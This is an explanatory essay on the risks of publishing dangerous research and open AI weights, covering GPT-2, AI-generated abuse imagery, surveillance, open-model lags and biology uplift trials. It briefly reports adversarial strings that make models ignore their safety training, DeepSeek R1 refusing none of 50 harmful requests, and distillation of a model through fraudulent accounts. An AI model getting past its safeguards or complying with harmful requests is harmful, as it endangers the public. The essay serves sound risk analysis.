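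OpenAI monitored websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were doing so on any scale, and most of them seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement prompted the discussion, which had died down by May. OpenAI's warning may therefore have drawn people's attention to the potential for misuse, much as American warnings about anthrax drew al-Qaeda's attention to it. Solaiman and colleagues also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and acknowledged that they could not see what skilled and secretive groups were doing.

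People quickly found legitimate uses for GPT-2. Programmers used it to complete lines of code, the company Grammarly used it in research on correcting grammar, and others used it to write poems and games.

The lack of misuse does not show that the delay was unnecessary, or that it worked. GPT-2 was probably too weak to be much use to propagandists, since it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. Later models were much better, and in May 2024 OpenAI reported shutting down five covert influence campaigns run by its customers. None had gained much of an audience. OpenAI could catch them because they were using its servers, but nobody can monitor the use of downloaded weights in a comparable way.

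### Weaknesses without a patch

OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Gokaslan objected that people in that field who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said such models weren't dangerous, but later said they were and that this was a reason to release them.

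Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides chose the wrong comparison. Many misuses of AI have no patch, because they exploit ordinary habits that people have good reasons to keep. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone and got a company to send them money. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice. Telling the public to trust nothing it hears would be a poor remedy, because people would disbelieve true information as well.

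Detecting AI's output might be an alternative to a patch. Researchers at the University of Washington, led by Rowan Zellers, built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to learn how to recognise it. Grover identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector. Zellers argued that attackers could easily build such a model and that defenders needed a copy, so his team released it. But a propagandist can also run the detector and publish only the articles that pass. The team found that those articles were harder to catch unless the detector had been trained on many of them. A voice detector would have a different problem, because someone would have to monitor private telephone calls.

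Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that defenders gain much from publication. Many defenders are companies like Facebook, which employ enough AI researchers to find the relevant results themselves. Some attackers could do that too, but most spammers and fraudsters could not.

The reply that openness helps defenders is stronger when the weakness is in the model itself. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had memorised hundreds of passages from its training data, including people's names and telephone numbers. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data before training. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters that made open models ignore their safety training. The same strings worked on closed models, in up to 88% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers told the companies before publishing. No complete fix exists,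 but the companies might otherwise have learned of the weakness when someone exploited it.

### Abuse images

The clearest documented harm from open weights is sexual imagery of children. In August 2022 the London company Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, intending to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

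The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, first reported on AI-generated ones in 2023. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) records 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. About 65% of them fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the number of AI-generated still images rose from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the 2025 rate.

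Many of the images show real children. Offenders adapt open models to depict a particular child, often a victim of earlier abuse whose pictures still circulate. They share a free model trained on pictures of one such victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia. She was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. In December 2025 analysts found 202 models adapted for abuse imagery on a single forum, including some made to depict particular children.

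These figures cover only what one organisation's analysts found and assessed, so better searching would also raise them. They miss material that offenders keep on their own computers or share in encrypted messages. American figures are even harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a rise from 4,700 reports in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, but warns that reports are not counts of separate victims or images, and that many don't establish what part AI played.

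The IWF calls open models the offenders' "tool of choice". On some forums, offenders warn one another against commercial services, which might record what they do, and ban members who use them. This is unusually direct evidence that releasing the weights mattered. It does not show that Stability AI's decision was decisive, because another developer might soon have released a similar model.

Closed models can cause the same kind of harm when their owners are careless. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers. By contrast, when the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion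 1.5 from a popular download site in August 2024, copies stayed in use worldwide.

Developers have more control over a model before they release it. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. Many users complained and kept using the old version. The data for the early versions had come from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of web images. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University found that the list included links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. Its compilers withdrew it and issued a cleaned version in 2024. Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public, whereas most companies keep their training data secret.

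In Britain it is now a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt or distribute a model designed to generate child sexual abuse material, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). When the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed the law in March, the European Union was negotiating a similar ban, and no American federal law explicitly covered such models. These laws target models built for abuse and leave general-purpose image models legal.

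### Computer vision and surveillance

Papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, have also helped developers of surveillance technology. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Nature Asia (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in a random sample involved extracting data about people. Researchers often obscured this by calling people "objects". The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Birhane told LatestLY that the study had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", although most people assume that only a small part of the field does harm.

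The study is good evidence that the makers of surveillance technology read this research, but its percentages are easy to overinterpret. A paper that extracts data about people may have nothing to do with surveillance, since driverless cars, for example, have to detect pedestrians. The field also grew enormously over those decades, which must account for part of the fivefold rise. And a patent shows that somebody hoped to sell an invention, but not that anyone used it.

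Kalluri and colleagues did not try to estimate what the inventors would have done without the papers. Large technology companies and several governments could have paid for the same research in secret. Smaller firms probably gained more, especially from published data. In 2016 Microsoft released a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people to help researchers train face recognition. Most of those people had never been asked for permission. Users of the collection included Chinese companies that supplied the police. Microsoft took it down in 2019, but other people had already copied it.

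### What open models have been used for

Researchers who have a model's weights can study it in ways that a company's website doesn't allow, such as tracing how it reaches an answer. They can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a company may retire a model it hosts. Carlini's work on GPT-2 and Zou's on safety training both used open models.

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the hospital. In 2025 Thomas Buckley and colleagues at Harvard tested Meta's largest Llama model on 70 difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal. The model included the right diagnosis among its suggestions in 70% of the cases, compared with 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The open model matched the closed one on this test, but written cases are tidier than real patients, so the result doesn't show how much either would help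 a doctor.

Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla makes open software and campaigns for it, but this comparison uses an outside company's scores and published prices. The report also describes an app that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone in East Africa, without a signal, and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code. Another example is a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so this example supports local control at least as much as openness.

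Few people have measured the total benefit. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models where these were good enough. Most had not switched, perhaps because they did not know about the saving or because they valued reliability and support, which the estimate left out.

Use of open models has grown since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. They think that by August 2026 the best open models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That was twice what OpenAI had handled for its business customers in March, although token volume is a poor measure of the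 work's value.

### The laboratories publish less

While open models improved, the leading American laboratories became more secretive. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or method, citing competition and safety. Both were reasons to withhold details, so outsiders can't tell how much each counted. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on a Stanford index of how much AI companies disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the criteria had also changed.

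In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom identified one pressure against secrecy. Young researchers want to publish so that other employers can see how good they are, and a laboratory that wants to hire the best has to let them. Companies have since found that they can also attract these researchers with very high salaries.

DeepSeek took the opposite course. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but hid the details and most of the model's reasoning. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which was about as good, together with its weights and a paper on the method. R1 learned largely by attempting mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote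 a group of answers, and DeepSeek calculated

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ (the spread of scores in the group).

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Within days, a group at Berkeley reported the same effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, with more on safety at the referees' request. In it, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000.

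DeepSeek might not have tried training a reasoning model so soon if OpenAI had not shown that it worked. Announcing o1 revealed this, the most valuable fact about it, just as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb worked. DeepSeek then published its method, making it available to everyone, including people with no interest in safety. Cisco's researchers sent 50 harmful requests to DeepSeek's model, R1, and it refused none of them.

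DeepSeek did not release its training data, which is usual for open models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can use such a model freely but can't fully check how its developer made it.

Even when a company keeps a model's weights secret, competitors can copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can limit such copying by checking who its customers are, but can't prevent it entirely as long as it sells the model's answers.

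### How far behind open models are

If open models soon match closed ones, withholding a closed model's weights only delays public access to a model of similar ability. Several people measured this delay in the second half of 2026 by checking how much earlier the best closed model had reached the best open model's current score.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days |
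| The same, American open models only (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average gap (Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla) | about 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

The figures from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, are the most recent. The leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's estimate concerns tasks ranked by how long they take a skilled person. The length that closed models can manage has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

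2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long.

For tasks well within both models' reach, the difference hardly matters.

The longer lag in cybersecurity comes from Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A company that restricts a model that is good at finding software flaws may gain defenders about that much time. The organisations to which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could expect about half a year to make repairs before anyone could download a similar model. All these comparisons depend on the tests, and a developer can tune a model to do well on a known test, so the true lags may be longer.

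### Openness and the race between developers

In 2017 Bostrom was mainly concerned with much more capable systems. He expected openness to do only a little net good in the short term, because so much was already public. In the long run he feared it would narrow the gaps between competing developers, because if they all had the same algorithms, they would differ only in computing power and data.

A developer in a close race can't easily stop to make its system safe. Bostrom imagines safety work that can begin only when the rest of the system is finished, and that takes six months. The developer can do that work without losing its place only if

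lead over the nearest rival > time the safety work takes.

The same applies if the safe version is slower than the unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead regardless. But openness makes it harder for one company or small group to keep the benefits of AI, or the power it gives, for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, but is much less sure about openness of code and scientific results.

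By Raschka's measure, a leading laboratory that paused for six months in December 2026 would fall behind a model that anyone can download. But its closest competitors are other secretive laboratories. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index of general ability in October, with Google just behind. These companies were still level years after they had stopped publishing their best methods. They all started from the same open literature, and they hire one another's staff. Open weights may add to the pressure not to pause, but the decline in openness since 2020 has not removed it.

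### Vetted users and governments

Developers have tried giving powerful models only to people they trust. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview on servers under its control, so its chosen users could use the model but had no copy to leak. This is more secure, but it means a private company decides who may use its best tool to defend themselves.

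OpenAI returned to releasing open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, because they assumed others would try. They concluded that the resulting model added little to what existing open models could do. This comparison is the marginal risk test of Kapoor and colleagues. Like reviewing pathogen papers one at a time, it can miss risks that add up over many releases.

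Governments have mostly not restricted open weights. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended monitoring for new risks. A year later the Trump administration encouraged open models, partly to keep other countries from depending on Chinese ones. China also promotes open models. The European Union exempts their developers from some documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk" under the law.

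Policymakers in Washington debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would have done little to limit who could get these models, because the best ones come from China and anyone can already download them. But it could have stopped American companies from releasing better ones.

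## How far the record can predict what comes next

People who oppose restrictions on open models, or on publication in general, often argue from precedent. Scientists have published alarming results for decades and the predicted disasters mostly did not happen, so the next alarming result should be safe to publish too. The argument has four steps:

1. Few past publications led to disaster, so the risk from each one is low.
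2. The cases we know about are a fair sample of all the cases.
3. The new technology resembles the old ones.
4. The conditions that kept earlier harms small still hold.

Each step can fail even if the others are sound.

### What 20 quiet papers prove

Suppose scientists have published 20 papers that experts considered dangerous, and none has led to a disaster. If each paper independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing no disaster in n papers is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which

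(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is rough for small numbers of papers and very good for large ones.

| Papers without a disaster | Approximate upper bound (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45.1% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |

A clean record of 20 papers is compatible with any risk from zero to about one in seven per paper. If a disaster would kill a million people, the upper bound implies an expected loss of 139,000 lives per paper. The true risk is probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the record, such as from the difficulty of using the method.

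Even this bound may be too low, because it assumes that the papers are independent. Perhaps no disaster followed because no terrorist group in those years had a competent microbiologist. All 20 outcomes would then have the same cause, and would be little more evidence than a single paper, for which the bound is 95%. The calculation also assumes that a paper that has not yet led to disaster never will, but drug sellers took up the nitazenes some 60 years after chemists first made them.

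Small samples are especially misleading when rare, extreme harms dominate the average. Imagine 1,000 papers, of which 999 save 100 lives each and one kills a million people. The average effect is

(999 × 100 − 1,000,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ −900 lives per paper.

Someone who examined 20 of these papers at random would have a 98% chance of missing the disastrous one and concluding that a typical paper saves 100 lives. That figure would be correct for the typical paper but far from the average. A small sample can also miss rare benefits. One discovery like penicillin can outweigh thousands of ordinary papers, and an editor who blocked 20 papers might never learn that one of them would have led to such a discovery.

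A good outcome can also hide how close the bad one came. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but President Kennedy put the chance of one during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the two countries had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who looked at the same history and think the danger was always very low.

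### Bostrom's urn

In the same paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). He asks whether the urn also contains a black ball, an invention that always destroys the civilisation that makes it, or does so unless that civilisation takes exceptional steps to prevent it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks we have avoided a black one so far by luck rather than careful policy.

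Bostrom's main example concerns Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Secrecy could have gained some time, but probably not much.

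Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have very varied motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

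In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the urn is too crude a model. He objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove and that new technologies grow out of existing ones in ways that people can study. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance so that we can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He points out that a good car mechanic doesn't know every part of a car but does know which ones are likely to fail. However, a map of undiscovered weapons would itself be a serious information hazard, so someone would have to decide who could see it.

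A black ball may never come up, although the image of the urn also suggests that one eventually must. If the chance of drawing one stayed at 1% per decade, the cumulative chance would reach 63% over 1,000 years. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every decade as defences improved, the cumulative chance would never go much above 10%. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth.

Much of the argument over Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" concerns surveillance. A reply to the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that Bostrom's claim is narrow. He considers mass surveillance necessary if one malicious person could use a biological technology to start a pandemic that kills billions. He also says that the case for such measures is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. A record without any black balls, his term for technologies that by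 default destroy the civilization that invents them, can't supply that probability. His urn metaphor shows why a long run of white balls doesn't prove the rest are safe, but it doesn't help in deciding whether a particular paper is dangerous.

### Missing cases

The second step of the argument from precedent depends on the known cases being a fair sample. Several kinds of case are missing, and their absence biases the record in different directions.

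Successful secrecy leaves few traces, so the historical record makes withholding look less effective than it is, a bias that favours openness. Bostrom thinks scientists' attempts to censor themselves have been mostly half-hearted and ineffective, but he admits that a successful attempt might never appear in the public record. Historians know about the plutonium papers of 1941 because the journal eventually printed them. Misuse by secret weapons programmes also goes unrecorded, which makes openness look safer than it is.

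The benefits of openness are also hard to see because they are spread so thinly. A coroner may record that a nitazene contributed to a death, but no official records that a patient survived because a chemist once read a particular paper. Economists needed data on nearly 28,000 genes to detect the harm done by Celera's mild restrictions. This bias makes openness look worse than it is, and historians add to it by writing about the few papers that frightened people and ignoring the millions that didn't.

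Public disputes may change the outcome of publication. Bostrom suggests that the argument over the H5N1 bird flu papers drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. If so, trying to reduce the danger in such a case also adds to it.

A stranger bias affects the very worst disasters, because nobody is left to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate it with a supervolcano. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and suppose that the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, only 50 still have inhabitants afterwards. People on the 550 inhabited planets then look into their own past, and just 50 of those planets, or 9.1%, show signs of an eruption. The true rate was 5.5 times as high. In general,

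true probability ÷ apparent probability = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q,

where P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history can't justify any confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids, and on their account the bias makes the past look safer than it was.

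Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet don't know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 1%. With the same 10% chance of surviving an eruption, they are about 360 times as likely to last ten periods if the chance of an eruption is 1%. Anyone alive after ten periods should therefore think the lower figure much more likely. Thomas argues that this cancels the bias, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. He compares it to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make anyone confident that heads are rare.

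Thomas seems to be right that survival counts as evidence, but he says his conclusion needs a large number of trials, and a technology only a few decades old doesn't have them. The dispute also matters less for publishing than it might seem, because observers could have recorded nearly all the harms that people fear from published research. Even a pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of survivors.

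### Choosing the comparison

The third step requires the new technology to resemble the old ones, but the old ones differed a great deal from one another. The table gives rough judgements of five features that affected what happened after publication.

| Published knowledge | Can defenders repair the weakness? | Scarce materials | Skill needed | Groups able to misuse it | Speed of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
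| Nuclear weapon designs | No | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high | Some states | Years to decades |
| Software flaws | Usually, within weeks | None | Moderate and falling | Thousands | Hours to days |
| New street drugs | No, though an antidote may treat overdoses | Few | A competent chemist | Many illicit laboratories | Months, once sellers take an interest |
| Dangerous pathogens | Slowly, if a vaccine is possible | Sometimes a sample | High | Some states and a few specialists | Weeks, if the germ spreads between people |
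| AI model weights | Not in copies people already have | Computer chips | Low | Anyone with suitable hardware | Days |

Different things limited the harm from open publication in different fields. Scarce materials did most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, quick repairs helped with software, and the skill required was the main obstacle with pathogens. Street drugs had none of these protections, and published research on them probably contributed to deaths. Openness has usually worked, but through luck that differed from field to field, so a forecaster has to ask which of these protections the next technology will have.

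People tend to choose the comparison that suits them, as AI researchers did when they borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest considering other areas too, including physical attacks. A small drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and strike it at many points, so the owner can know about the danger and still have no cheap way to remove it.

Model weights do badly on most of these features, but many of the harms people fear from AI would still depend on something in another row. For example, someone might learn from a model how a nuclear bomb works, but they would still need to obtain the uranium.

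The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI belongs with earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they apply this view to everything people call AI and contrast it with the expectation of superintelligence. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, they argue that a new method doesn't change society until people have built products on it and reorganised their work, and that buying more chips isn't enough to speed this up. They therefore consider it premature to try to prevent catastrophes from much more advanced AI, because early laws would aim at the wrong targets. They compare this with preparing for an industrial world at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

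The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually and people saw them coming, that doesn't make AI continuous with what came before, because a slow transformation can still be completely different in kind.

Some of the history supports Narayanan and Kapoor on early precautions. OpenAI held back GPT-2 mainly for fear of fake text, while the clearest documented harm from open weights later came from image generators. Their argument about speed is less reassuring about misuse. A hospital adopts AI slowly because it has to protect patients, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. A criminal can skip all of that, and attackers now often exploit a software flaw on or before the day it becomes public. AI could change the economy gradually and still spread quickly among people who want to misuse it. However, anyone who has to make or handle something physical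 faces delays unrelated to regulation.

### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

The fourth step is that the old protections still hold. In biology the most important was probably the difficulty of the work. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, reports that Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, had read a Japanese paper on the technique he hoped to use when he was a graduate student. A postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory that produced the paper had tried the technique for six months without success and had to go to Paris for training. If an AI model could provide that training, a published paper would be much more useful to a group like Aum.

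*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks attempting five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without some of the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

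Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. The researchers therefore also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis beforehand, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

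Other results also suggested a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and in one task the group succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

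In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans dispute many readers' view that the result proved hands-on skill was the obstacle. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, they went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, people had to choose the right materials and method before doing the work by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and 12 succeeded, or 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%.

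The models often gave wrong advice, so some participants failed before their manual skill was tested. But the 29 were probably among the more capable participants, and the others might not have done as well even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to show a larger benefit.

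Trials on a computer can't show how much AI would help in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, 10 people from subjects such as English and philosophy were given written questions, and 47 with a technical background were given programming tasks. Such a study can measure whether AI improves someone's knowledge and planning, but it doesn't test practical skills such as keeping a culture alive.

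Recent models still have trouble with some of the judgement laboratory work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked five AI agents what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. Scientists' experience seems consistent with this. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

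The shortage of skill was still a protection in the summer of 2025. Part of it was a shortage of good advice, and AI developers are improving the advice with every new model. Anyone who extrapolates from the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda is relying on a protection that is weakening at an unmeasured rate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Both optimists and pessimists have made predictions about dangerous knowledge, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

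| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933: useful energy from nuclear reactions is "moonshine" | A working reactor in 1942 and atomic bombs in 1945 |
| Biologists, 1974: engineered bacteria might escape and spread disease | No known epidemic |
| Kibler, 1979: the NSA will lose its technical lead in cryptography | Correct |
| American officials, 1990s: encryption will defeat police wiretaps | Very rare before 2015, but 28% of wiretaps in 2025 |
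| American public figures, after 2001: terrorists will cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years | No such attack by 2018 |
| Supporters of the H5N1 papers, 2012: publication will improve surveillance and vaccines | Some help with surveillance, no proven gain for vaccines |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could use GPT-2 to produce fake news | Little sign of misuse during the nine-month release |

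Leitenberg reviewed the terrorism forecasts in 2018. He is scathing about the official exercises and risk assessments of the time, whose planners modelled wind, temperature and humidity in great detail but assumed a high-quality weapon without asking who could have made it. The Islamic State's mustard gas in 2015 was the closest any terrorist group came to repeating Aum's chemical success, and he found no reported deaths from it. He attributes the biological failures to the lack of a dangerous strain and competent people, both of which the sender of the anthrax letters had.

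A run of years without a mass-casualty attack counts heavily against forecasts of high risk and hardly at all against forecasts of low risk. Suppose one person had put the chance of such an attack at 70% per decade and another at 1% per year. The first forecast implies a probability of about 13% for 17 years without an attack, and the second implies about 84%. The years from 2001 to 2018 should therefore have made people doubt the first forecast but not the second.

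The optimists made worse mistakes about what was possible. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone, yet he dismissed the prospect of atomic power in 1933, and engineers built a reactor within ten years. Nobody seems to have made any forecast about the nitazenes, because neither optimists nor pessimists were paying attention to old research on painkillers.

Forecasters did better when they looked at particular obstacles rather than being generally hopeful or afraid. Szilard wanted to know how many neutrons each fission released, and Kibler considered who else would learn the NSA's methods. The features in the earlier table concern similar obstacles, and they fit the outcomes fairly well, especially when combined with motive. Street drugs, attacks on unpatched software and AI-generated abuse images all became common. They needed no scarce materials, the skill was widely available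 or came with the product, and many people had an ordinary motive, such as money. Terrorist epidemics needed rare skill, sometimes a rare sample, and the wish to kill thousands of strangers, and few people have all of these.

Anyone choosing these features already knows the outcomes, so the features' fit to past cases is weaker evidence than it looks. They also predict how often misuse will happen better than how bad the worst case will be. The anthrax letters took only one skilled person with an unusual motive, and one person with a contagious germ could do far more damage. A fairer test would be to rate new publications before their outcomes are known and check the ratings in ten or twenty years.
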